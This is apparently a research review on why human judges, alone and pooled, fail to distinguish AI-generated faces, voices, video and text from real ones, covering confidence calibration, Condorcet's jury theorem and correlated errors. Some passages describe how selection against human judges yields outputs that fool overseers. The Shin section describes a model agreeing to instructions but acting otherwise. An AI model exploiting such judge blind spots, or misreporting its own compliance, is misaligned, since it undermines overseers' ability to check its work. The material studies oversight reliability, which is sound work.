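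If a flaw disappears from generated faces, looking for it no longer helps, but that alone only moves accuracy towards 50%. Relying on an outdated cue pushes people below chance only if the cue is now more common in real items. Grammatical errors meet that condition, since raters in Jakesch and colleagues' study found them in 20% of human-written profiles and 15% of generated ones. The same could happen with photographs if real ones contain odd shadows or blurred edges that generated ones lack, but this is conjecture.

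A cue's usefulness can also differ between image generators. Miller and colleagues' participants took smooth skin as a sign that a face was artificial, but this made no significant difference to how well they told StyleGAN2 faces from photographs. Ivory and colleagues found that people who reported relying more on skin smoothness were more accurate with the Firefly faces.

There is therefore solid evidence that people use poor cues, but little that they use them because the cues once worked. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, by comparing people who had learned to spot older generators' mistakes with people who hadn't.

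### Assuming that content is genuine

Truth-default theory, which comes from research on lying, holds that people assume a message is honest unless something makes them suspicious. Ivory and colleagues suggest that a similar default may explain why their participants answered "real" too often. Half of the items were real, but participants gave that answer for 58% of the faces and 53% of the voices.

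People who assume by default that things are genuine make the same errors, because they all miss the fakes that arouse no suspicion. But this default is a response bias, so it cannot explain why people would judge fakes to be genuine more often than the real items. Kramer and colleagues' participants leaned strongly towards answering "real photo" (c = +0.51), and their negative d′ needs a separate explanation.

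People do not always lean toward trust. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock said his research with Jakesch and Naaman started from the idea that people trust by default. Yet the readers they studied judged only 52% of profiles to be human-written, whether a person or a model had written them.

Where people do lean toward answering "real", they may do so because they look for flaws and find none, rather than because of a default assumption.

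### What remains after judges have filtered

None of the explanations so far requires anyone to choose or train outputs to please human judges. Even StyleGAN2 learned to fool another neural network, not people. Selection by human judges can also create shared errors. Suppose a model produces 100 wrong answers, and judges catch 90 and discard them. The remaining ten all look right to the judges, so the share of errors they catch falls from 90% to zero.

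Whether this pushes judges below chance depends on how often they also reject right answers. Suppose they reject 20% of them. They then see pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and guess whenever both look equally good.

| What the judges have filtered | Wrong answers that look right | Right answers that look right | Correct choices on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Both kinds of answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |
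| Wrong answers only | 100% | 80% | 40% |

In the last row, the right answer looks wrong in a fifth of the pairs, so the judges choose the wrong one. They guess in the rest. Their ability is the same in all three rows. An experiment that compares the most convincing generated items with an ordinary sample of human work resembles the last row.

The example assumes that the judges' misses are systematic. If they were purely random, a new judge would catch about nine of the ten remaining errors. Real filters fall between these extremes. In Liang and colleagues' study of crisis videos, new reviewers accepted many but not all of the generated clips that had fooled the first three.

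Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect of selection. They trained classifiers to predict which profiles readers would judge human, used the classifiers to select generated profiles likely to pass as human, and showed these to new readers. Readers judged 66% of the selected profiles human, compared with 52% of ordinary generated profiles and 52% of human-written ones. On a test with equal numbers of selected and human-written profiles, they would have been right 43% of the time. Selection therefore took readers from chance accuracy to being wrong more often than right, even though readers in the main experiments had agreed with each other only slightly.

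The same filtering could happen when developers train a model against a reward model, or when reviewers decide which AI-written safety research to accept. It could also happen deliberately. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) points out that published advice on spotting fake reviews also shows which patterns a generator should avoid, although it found little direct evidence of this in consumer settings.

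Researchers also filter generated items when they hand-pick them, as some of those described earlier did. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research on art in which people's ability to detect AI work depended on whether the researchers had pre-selected it or chosen it at random. Miller and colleagues used faces from researchers who had removed images with obvious flaws. But those researchers had screened faces of every ethnic group in the same way, and only the White faces produced a reversal, so screening alone does not explain the reversal.

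## Do people know when they are likely to be wrong?

People often have some sense of which of their answers are right, but mainly on items that most people get right. On items that mislead most people, confident answers tend to be less accurate than hesitant ones. Keeping only the labels that people feel sure about can therefore improve the data on ordinary items but make it worse on misleading ones.

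### How to measure confidence against accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers ask judges how likely each of their answers is to be correct. They then group the answers by confidence, such as 70% to 79%, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. When each question has two options, the confidence scale usually runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%.

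Suppose a judge answers 100 questions with 80% confidence each time and gets 40 right. The judge is overconfident by 40 percentage points. The Brier score captures this in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Each correct answer contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each wrong one contributes (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64:

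Brier score = 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40

Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so this judge's stated confidence is worse than an admission of ignorance.

Because the judge's confidence never varies, the score also equals (0.80 − 0.40)² + 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.16 + 0.24. The 0.16 comes from overconfidence, and the judge could remove it by stating 40% confidence instead of 80%. The 0.24 remains because the judge gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. To reduce it, the judge would need resolution, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, notes that a person can have perfect calibration with very low resolution, and vice versa.

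The table compares this judge with two others who also average 80% confidence and 40% accuracy but say "90%" on half the questions and "70%" on the rest.

| Judge | Accuracy when 90% confident | Accuracy when 70% confident | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident throughout | – | – | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| More confident when right | 60% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| More confident when wrong | 20% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

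The last column shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ivory and colleagues used this measure in their study of faces and voices. At 0.5, confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and below 0.5 it is misleading.

All three judges are equally overconfident, but only the one who is more confident when right gives confidence ratings that help identify correct answers. Telling the judge who is more confident when wrong to be more modest would lower that judge's ratings without correcting their order.

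AI models can also be almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's confidence in its ECG readings averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, and its Brier score was 0.40.

### Confidence about generated faces

In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated controls who were somewhat better than average with faces. Each person judged 200 faces and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Half the faces were photographs of White men and women, and half were generated faces with matching gender, pose and expression. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws.

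When asked to spot AI-generated faces, the controls were right 50.7% of the time and the super-recognisers 57.3%. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that super-recognisers were more likely to be right when they felt highly confident, while the controls' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Dunn told Gilbert that people were consistently confident that they could spot generated faces, even when their performance did not justify it.

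The near-zero overall correlation between the controls' confidence and accuracy has two possible explanations. The controls may have been guessing, in which case they could not have known which guesses were right. Or their confident answers may have been right on some faces and wrong on others, and the two patterns cancelled out. The controls did use a cue, since they tended to assume that older-looking faces were real, but the overall correlation is consistent with both explanations.

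The controls also did better than most people would. The super-recognisers beat a more typical sample by 15 points, which implies that the typical sample scored about 42%, the same as Gray and colleagues' untrained controls on pairs of faces.

### Other images, voices, video and text

When people perform above chance, their confidence is sometimes a useful guide to their accuracy, as it was for the super-recognisers. Ivory and colleagues' participants could to some extent tell both generated faces and generated voices from real ones, but their confidence tracked their accuracy only for faces.

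In other studies, participants rate their confidence only once, at the end. These ratings can show whether confident people do better, but not which of their answers to trust. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 people were right about 85% of the time, and those who felt more confident tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.38). In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people two sets of real and manipulated videos. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 12 points on one set and 13 on the other. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.36 on the first set and a negligible 0.09 on the second. In Miller and colleagues' study, the participants who made the most errors about faces were the most confident.

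The clearest evidence that people can be less accurate on the answers they are more confident in comes from a study of text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. They tried to pick the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who received no feedback until the end were right 55.4% of the time overall, but less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 13% lower odds of being right.

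These readers used at least one cue backwards. They found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs but tended to assume that a person had written the easier passage. This assumption cannot fully explain the link between high confidence and error, because the link remained when the researchers adjusted for readability. Readers also expected AI text to be formal, static and tightly connected.

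A study of scam calls reports even lower accuracy, but its evidence is weak. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played eight AI-generated and eight human recordings to 22 people. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time and were often moderately or highly confident in their mistakes. The recordings came from only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. The paper also reports a d′ of about zero, whereas 37.5% accuracy on a balanced test would normally imply about −0.6.

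### Confidence follows the popular answer

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), by the psychologist Asher Koriat, offers an explanation of why confidence is sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Koriat asked 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He deliberately included questions likely to mislead people, then grouped the questions by how the students had answered. He counted a question as having a clear majority if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, the smallest majority that differs significantly from an even split.

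| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence–accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | +0.04 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

The 2008 article swaps the accuracy and confidence figures in the top row. The supplement to *When Are Two Heads Better Than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) confirms that 80.6% is the accuracy. Each correlation is for a single student and is positive if that student tended to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

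On the 13 misleading questions, the students were overconfident by 46 points, and those who chose the wrong answer were more confident on average (70.6%) than those who chose the right one (65.9%). On questions that most students got right, those who answered correctly were more confident (80.5% versus 66.8%). The reversal on the misleading questions appeared among students with more general knowledge as well as those with less.

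Across all 105 questions, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was +0.24, which suggests that people had a modest but useful sense overall of when they were likely to be wrong. On some of them, however, confidence was misleading.

When Koriat matched questions on the size of the majority, students who gave the popular answer were more confident than those in the minority, even when the popular answer was wrong. The gap was 15.8 points when the popular answer was right and 4.8 points when it was wrong.

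Thirteen questions is a small number, and Koriat grouped them after seeing the answers. But the grouping did not use the confidence ratings, so it did not guarantee the reversal. Similar reversals appeared when people guessed the meanings of foreign words, recognised sentences they had studied, and compared the lengths of lines. Because Koriat sought out misleading questions, their share of the test does not show how common such questions are elsewhere.

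### Why a shared error feels like knowledge

In Koriat's self-consistency model, a person answering a question with two options thinks of several considerations, chooses the answer that most of them support, and feels more confident the more those considerations agree. Different people draw on much the same pool of considerations.

Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour the wrong answer, and that each person draws five at random and chooses the answer that most of them favour. About 84% of people will then choose the wrong answer. On average, 77% of their considerations will support their choice, compared with 64% for the people who choose the right answer. The people who are right feel less sure because their considerations conflict more.

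People can sense noise in their own judgment because conflicting considerations make them feel doubt. When most of their considerations lean in the same direction, they feel less doubt, so they can't sense a systematic error in the same way.

Hesitation is no better as a warning sign. The students Koriat tested chose the popular answer faster whether it was right or wrong, and were more confident in answers they reached quickly. The readers Milička and colleagues tested also answered faster when they felt more confident.

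This model could explain why confident readers did worst on the Czech texts, but that experiment did not test it. A direct test would group the pairs of texts by the majority's answer and compare confidence within each group, as Koriat did with questions.

### What happens when developers keep only confident labels

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat tested the effect of selecting answers by confidence. Koriat matched people who had worked alone into pairs and adjusted their confidence ratings so that nobody counted as more confident merely because they used higher numbers. For each item, Koriat took the answer of the more confident member. One analysis used judgments of which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Another reused the general-knowledge answers.

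| Items | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

On items that most people got right, choosing the more confident of a pair's two answers was more accurate than relying on the pair's better member. On items that most people got wrong, it was less accurate than relying on the better member, although this difference was not statistically significant for general knowledge. Choosing the less confident answer was the most accurate of the three methods on these items.

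This damage may not show in the overall score. Suppose a data set resembles the lines and shapes, and 10% of its items mislead most people. Selecting labels by confidence, instead of using the better judge's labels, would raise overall accuracy from about 77% to 79%, but it would also raise the share of wrong labels on the misleading items from 73% to 80%. Overall accuracy would fall only if more than about a third of the items were misleading.

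Weighting answers by confidence has the same weakness, though its effect can be smaller. If each student's answer to Koriat's general-knowledge questions counted in proportion to their stated confidence, the correct answers' share of the weight would rise from 81% to about 83% on the questions most students got right, but fall from 23% to about 22% on the misleading ones. Discarding the less confident answers would usually change both shares more.

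A developer who could identify the misleading items could prefer the less confident answers on them or reverse the majority's answer. In The Psychologist, Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asked whether any cues could show in advance which kind of problem a group faces. Average confidence is not a reliable cue. In Koriat's experiment, it was 69% on the misleading questions, between the averages for questions with no clear majority and questions that most students got right.

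A safer approach is to check a sample of labels against ground truth before filtering by confidence, and to compare accuracy at high and low confidence separately for each kind of item. If high-confidence labels are less accurate than low-confidence ones for one kind of item, filtering will make the labels for that kind less accurate.

### Can feedback restore calibration?

Milička and colleagues told some readers, chosen at random, the correct answer after every pair. These readers were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without feedback, and they improved as the test went on. A few readers without feedback were consistently wrong, but the researchers did not see this among readers who got feedback.

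Feedback changed which answers people felt confident about but barely changed their average confidence, which was 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without it. Readers who gave the top confidence rating were usually right with feedback, but wrong more often than right without it. Across the whole scale, however, the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback stopped higher confidence from going with lower accuracy than that it made confidence a reliable guide.

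Hashmi and colleagues also told people the correct answer after each video and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set of videos and from 60% to 68% on the other. Participants still repeated about half of their mistakes and changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may reflect memory of the answers rather than skill at spotting fakes. Participants rated their confidence only once for each set, after both rounds, so the study cannot show whether feedback improved calibration.

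Feedback doesn't always help. Jakesch and colleagues' readers stayed close to chance on short online profiles even when they learned the answer immediately. Perhaps feedback can teach people to stop trusting a misleading cue but can't help much if they find no useful one to replace it. The two experiments used different kinds of text and different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

To give useful feedback, a researcher needs to know the correct answers. This is easy in a detection experiment, because the researcher knows which items a model generated. It is much harder when people judge whether a long technical answer is correct. A researcher who relied on the majority's opinion instead would tell people they were wrong whenever they had correctly judged an item that misled the majority.

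The practice items also need to include enough misleading cases. If the popular answer is correct on nearly every item, feedback will mostly teach people to trust their confidence.

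## Do more judges help or hurt?

More judges help on items that each judge is more likely to get right than wrong, and hurt on misleading items, which each judge is more likely to get wrong. Most real collections contain some misleading items among many ordinary ones, so adding judges usually raises average accuracy but also makes the panel more reliably wrong about the misleading items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

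The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, writes that if each judge is right more than half the time, the theorem guarantees that the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows and that its chance of being right approaches 100%.

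The same formula also works in reverse. Two extra judges can change the result only if one answer was ahead by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other. They may overturn a right majority or rescue a wrong one, and the difference between those two probabilities gives the net effect:

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, (n + 1)/2) [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2) (2p − 1)

The last factor is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it, and all the other factors are positive. So when p is below one half, each extra pair of judges makes the majority less likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches zero as more judges are added.

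| One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 18% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 45% | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% | 84% |

The first row matches the rate at which Gray and colleagues' untrained participants recognised generated faces. If all the fakes were equally hard to spot and the judges were independent, a majority of five would recognise only 18% of them.

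That alone would not show that voting made the panel worse at telling fakes from photographs, because voting also magnifies response bias. The judge in the earlier example calls 31% of fakes and 25% of real items fake. A panel of 101 such judges would call practically everything real and score 50% on a balanced test, although each member alone would score 53%.

### Right on most items, wrong on the rest

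The theorem doesn't require judges to be equally good. Karge cites a 1989 proof that the majority verdict still approaches certain correctness as the group grows, if the judges' average accuracy is above 50%. That average is taken over judges and is easy to confuse with an average over items, which offers no such guarantee.

Suppose every judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Each judge's overall accuracy is 62%. The last column of the table shows the theorem's prediction for independent judges who are right 62% of the time on every item.

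| Judges | Ordinary items | Misleading items | All items | Prediction from 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% | 99% |

Accuracy levels off at 80% for a very large panel, because the panel is right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. Someone who tracked only overall accuracy would see steady improvement, even as the misleading items' share of all errors grew from 37% with one judge to 75% with 11 and practically 100% with 101.

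With a small panel, the true accuracy is almost the same as the accuracy predicted by assuming that judges make independent errors. A researcher who tested five judges per item could easily conclude that their errors were independent, and then greatly overestimate the accuracy of a hundred judges.

When a very large panel decides by majority vote, its accuracy is the share of items on which more than half of the judges are right. That share can be lower than the accuracy of a single judge. If judges are right 95% of the time on 40% of the items and 45% of the time on the rest, a single judge scores 65% but the panel scores only 40%.

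### Correlated errors and the error floor

A similar limit applies when judges give scores and someone averages them. As before, let b be the judges' average lean and σ² the variance of their remaining errors. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' remaining errors on the same item. The average of n judges then has

mean squared error = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, but b² + ρσ² remains. The b² term comes from a bias that affects every item in the same direction. The ρσ² term comes from biases that judges share but whose direction varies from item to item, as when every marker overrates one essay for its vocabulary and underrates another for its handwriting.

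In the earlier example, marks are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If different people mark each essay independently, the average of 100 marks has a mean squared error of 104. If the markers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the mean squared error is 223, and adding more markers cannot bring it below 220.

Averaging n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ reduces scatter as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. That number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added.

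| Correlation | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even very small correlations between judges' errors can matter. In the mixed-items example, the correlation between two judges' errors across all items is only 0.11, yet it limits the majority's accuracy to 80%. The readers of online profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.07. Because their accuracy was at chance, kappa is roughly the correlation between their errors, so even thousands of them would be equivalent to only about 14 independent readers.

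Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give the equivalent limit for yes-or-no votes. They assume that each vote depends on an underlying impression, and that judges' impressions of the same item have correlation ρ. If each judge is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−z(p)/√ρ) as the number of judges grows. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 14%, compared with 20% for a single judge.

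Correlation also limits the damage when judges do worse than chance, because a correlated panel behaves like a small one. In the same model, if each judge is right 45% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the panel's accuracy falls only to about 44%, however many judges vote.

Li and Hai measured these correlations in 28 language models that approved or rejected items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. The median correlation between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00, so taking the majority of three answers from one model had almost no benefit. These figures describe model judges, and people's errors may not be as strongly correlated.

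### Why agreement is weak evidence

If K independent judges, each with accuracy p, all give the same answer, that answer is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ), according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). For 11 judges with an accuracy of 62%, the probability is 99.5%. In the mixed-items example the judges also average 62%, but a unanimous verdict from 11 of them is right only 80% of the time. A unanimous verdict shows which answer people tend to give on that item, and on a fifth of the items that answer is wrong.

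Unanimity can even be worse evidence than a near-unanimous vote. Suppose half of a set of answers are correct, and 11 judges vote independently, each approving a correct answer 80% of the time. Each judge approves most wrong answers only 20% of the time, but a tenth of the wrong answers are so persuasive that each judge approves them 98% of the time. An answer approved by exactly ten judges is then 93% likely to be correct, but one approved by all 11 is only 52% likely. This is because at least one judge usually rejects a correct answer, while all 11 usually approve a persuasive wrong one. Li and Hai note that unanimity can be the worse evidence when judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones.

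A healthy panel should therefore produce some disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent judges with 90% accuracy will have at least two judges on each side about 61% of the time, although their majority is almost certain to be right. When a panel splits less often than independence predicts, the items may be easy, or the judges may vary in ability. If neither explains it, shared errors are the likely reason.

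Unanimous mistakes do occur with realistic content, as with the generated crisis clips that all five of Liang and colleagues' reviewers called real.

### Crowds that judge deepfake video and speech

Groh, Epstein and colleagues ran an early large test of pooling in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021, published in a journal in 2022). They showed 304 paid participants videos from a deepfake-detection contest, half of them altered, and asked how confident they were that each was fake. Individuals were right 66% of the time, while their averaged answers were right about 76% of the videos.

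Averaging the judgments improved accuracy, but by far less than the theorem predicts for independent judges. Each video received roughly a hundred judgments. A majority of a hundred independent judges with 66% accuracy would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but the average opinion was wrong on about a quarter of the videos.

Part of the shortfall may come from response bias. Participants recognised 57% of the fakes and 75% of the real videos, and they answered "real" much more often than "fake". In a separate experiment, visitors to the researchers' website saw each deepfake beside the original video. A majority vote among those who judged at least ten pairs would have been correct on 53 of the 56 pairs, or about 95%. But this experiment used different videos and participants, and seeing the original makes the task easier.

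More recent results look better for crowds. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 200 people judged either a standard set of deepfakes or home recordings in which the researchers had swapped faces. The researchers averaged the ratings for each video, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate on other videos.

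| Videos | One person | Pooled ratings | Five independent judges, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 74.3% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Home recordings | 78.4% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

The last column gives the group accuracy that Condorcet's formula predicts from the accuracy of one person. Each video received about six ratings, and six votes with ties broken at random are as accurate as five. The strikingly close match doesn't establish that the errors were independent. Weighting and confidence ratings may have offset some correlation, and a panel this small would be unlikely to reveal a group of misleading videos.

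The errors that survived pooling show some sign of such a group. Pooling reduced the share of confident mistakes from 19% to 1.9% on the standard set and from 17% to 1.0% on the home recordings. Of the 27 confident mistakes that remained across both sets, 22 were fakes that people took for real. The pooled AI detectors made no confident mistakes on these 27 videos. When Postiglione and colleagues averaged the human and AI verdicts, no confident mistakes were left. Adding judges who make different mistakes can correct errors that more judges of the same kind would repeat.

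Pooling worked well for speech too. *Warning*, a study of synthetic voices, measured how often a randomly chosen fake clip received a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen genuine one. The figure was 74% for individuals and 96% for pooled ratings. Because this measure compares ratings directly, a general habit of answering "genuine" doesn't lower it. Since pooling helped so much, most of the listeners' errors must have varied from person to person and cancelled out.

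### When a vote misses more fakes

The clearest example of a vote doing harm comes from *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026). The study used 48 videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. Each set of 48 had 12 authentic videos and 36 with altered sound, altered pictures or both. Ten paid workers judged each video.

| | AV-Deepfake1M | Trusted Media Challenge |
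|---|---|---|
| Altered videos missed, single judgments | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Altered videos missed, majority vote | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Authentic videos wrongly flagged, single judgments | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Authentic videos wrongly flagged, majority vote | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Voting reduced false alarms but increased missed fakes in both collections. Because three-quarters of the videos were altered, accuracy fell from 53% to 44% on the first collection and from 67% to 65% on the second. On an equal mix of altered and authentic videos, accuracy would have gone from 61% to 60% on the first and from 70% to 74% on the second, so voting mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

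The researchers counted a 5–5 tie as "authentic", which explains part of the increase in missed fakes. If all the altered AV-Deepfake1M videos had been equally hard and the judges independent, a vote with ties broken at random would have missed about 61% of them. Counting ties as authentic would have raised that to 73%, almost exactly the observed rate.

The rule can't explain the second collection as easily. Individual workers caught most of the fakes there, so if all the videos had been equally hard, the vote should have reduced the misses from 37% to about 29%, even with ties counted as authentic. Instead, misses rose to 44%. We would expect this if the collection combined fakes that most people catch with fakes that most people miss. Workers missed 23% of the fakes with altered pictures and 28% of those with altered sound, but 58% of those with both. The collection had only 36 altered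 videos, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Soprano and colleagues also point to a possible shared cause. The instructions did not tell workers to turn their sound on before the first video, and some may have started with it muted. Workers who can't hear a video will all miss its altered sound, so adding more of them won't help.

### Conflicting results on faces

Studies of generated faces disagree about whether pooling helps. *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces* (Kramer and Cartledge, 2024) had participants rate real and generated faces on a seven-point scale from synthetic to real, then repeat the whole test. Averaging different people's ratings improved accuracy, and larger groups did better. Averaging one person's two ratings helped little, as one would expect if people repeat most of their own mistakes. In a second experiment, participants answered only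 "synthetic" or "real". Majority voting was the best of three methods for combining answers in small groups, but another method did better in larger ones.

Dunn and colleagues also simulated groups. Dolan reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy significantly, while combining the controls' answers did not improve it.

The accuracy of the individual judges explains much more of the conflict than the generator does, because both studies used StyleGAN2 faces, as Gray and colleagues note. Dunn and colleagues' controls were right 50.7% of the time. Eight independent judges with that accuracy on every face would reach only about 51.5%, so a simulation would be unlikely to detect any gain. Eight independent judges at the super-recognisers' 57.3% would reach about 66%. Dunn and colleagues' findings for both groups therefore fit Condorcet's theorem. Kramer and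 Cartledge's gains also fit it if most people were right about most of the faces in their study.

The choice of faces could produce that difference between the studies. Dunn and colleagues removed images with obvious flaws and used only White faces, the kind on which Miller and colleagues found the reversal. The controls in Dunn's study also shared the assumption that older-looking people were real, so a group of them would make the same mistake on any face where that assumption is wrong.

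Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, give some support to this explanation. They pooled judgments from Miller and colleagues' experiment and a new one they ran, both on StyleGAN2 faces, and concluded that simple averaging fails and that results can depend on how much the faces vary in difficulty. Their work is a conference poster, and no published experiment has varied the mix of misleading faces while keeping the judges the same, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

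If it is right, pooling should lower accuracy for people who start below chance. Gray and colleagues' untrained controls scored 42% on pairs. Eight independent judges who each scored 42% would together score about 33% if every pair were equally misleading.

### A panel that identified none of 15 compliant responses

The evidence so far concerns images, video and sound. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether people can tell from an AI model's written output whether it followed instructions about how to do a task. For example, an auditor might tell a model to open each file individually, and the model might agree but process them all in one batch. A log of the model's actions provides the ground truth.

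Shin recruited ten non-experts to classify 29 items from the text alone, and excluded one from the main result because that person had seen information about the model's actions. The model had followed the instructions in 15 of the items. The majority of the remaining nine raters identified none of the 15.

This is weaker evidence of systematic error than it sounds. The raters had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. If an answer needed at least five of the nine votes to count as the majority's, a group of nine independent guessers would miss all 15 items about one time in ten. If the answer only needed the most votes, the chance would be under 1%, and a shared bias would be the better explanation.

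Even then, the result covers only the compliant items. Raters who suspected every response would also score zero on those items, while correctly identifying every response that broke the instructions. The raters agreed only slightly (kappa = 0.13), and the study had one author, few raters and few items.

Shin argues that the text doesn't contain enough information for any reader to reliably tell what the model did. Preliminary tests with six language models fit a milder version of this claim. The models classified 40% to 53% of the same items correctly on average, which suggests that the text contained some clues, though far fewer than the log. When judges can't see the clues they need, a larger panel can only pool guesses and shared assumptions.

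## Which ways of combining judgments can recover the truth when the majority is wrong?

No voting rule can recover the truth from votes alone when most judges are wrong. The methods that sometimes succeed also use something besides the votes, such as an assumption about how accurate the judges are, a set of items with known answers, or judges' predictions of how others will vote.

### Why votes are not enough

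Suppose that 60% of a set of images are fake, and that each judge independently calls 70% of the fakes and 30% of the real images fake. Suppose instead that 40% are fake, and that each judge calls 30% of the fakes and 70% of the real images fake. The judges are mostly right in the first case and mostly wrong in the second, but in both cases 60% of the images get "fake" votes from about 70% of judges, and the other 40% get them from about 30%. Collecting more votes would give more precise estimates of these shares, but it wouldn't show which case is true.

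In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out that statistical models of raters typically have two such solutions, one with cooperative raters and a mirror image with "adversarial" ones. A rater who correctly labels 40% of the yes items and 40% of the no items counts as adversarial, whatever their intentions. Han and colleagues exclude the mirror image by requiring every rater to say "yes" more often when the right answer is yes than when it is no. In signal detection terms, they assume that d′ is positive, which is false for people who judge generated faces to be real more often than they do real faces.

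The same ambiguity affects smaller groups of items. In the earlier example, judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Votes on a misleading fake look just like votes on an ordinary real image, so the full set of votes is also consistent with judges being right 70% of the time on every item. Assuming that the judges are better than chance overall doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because that is already true in this example, where their overall accuracy is 62%.

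### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Researchers now use it widely for labels from paid online workers. A Brandeis University lecture, *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025), breaks it into four steps:

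1. Take the majority's answer as a rough guess for each item.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often each judge gives each answer to each kind of item.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

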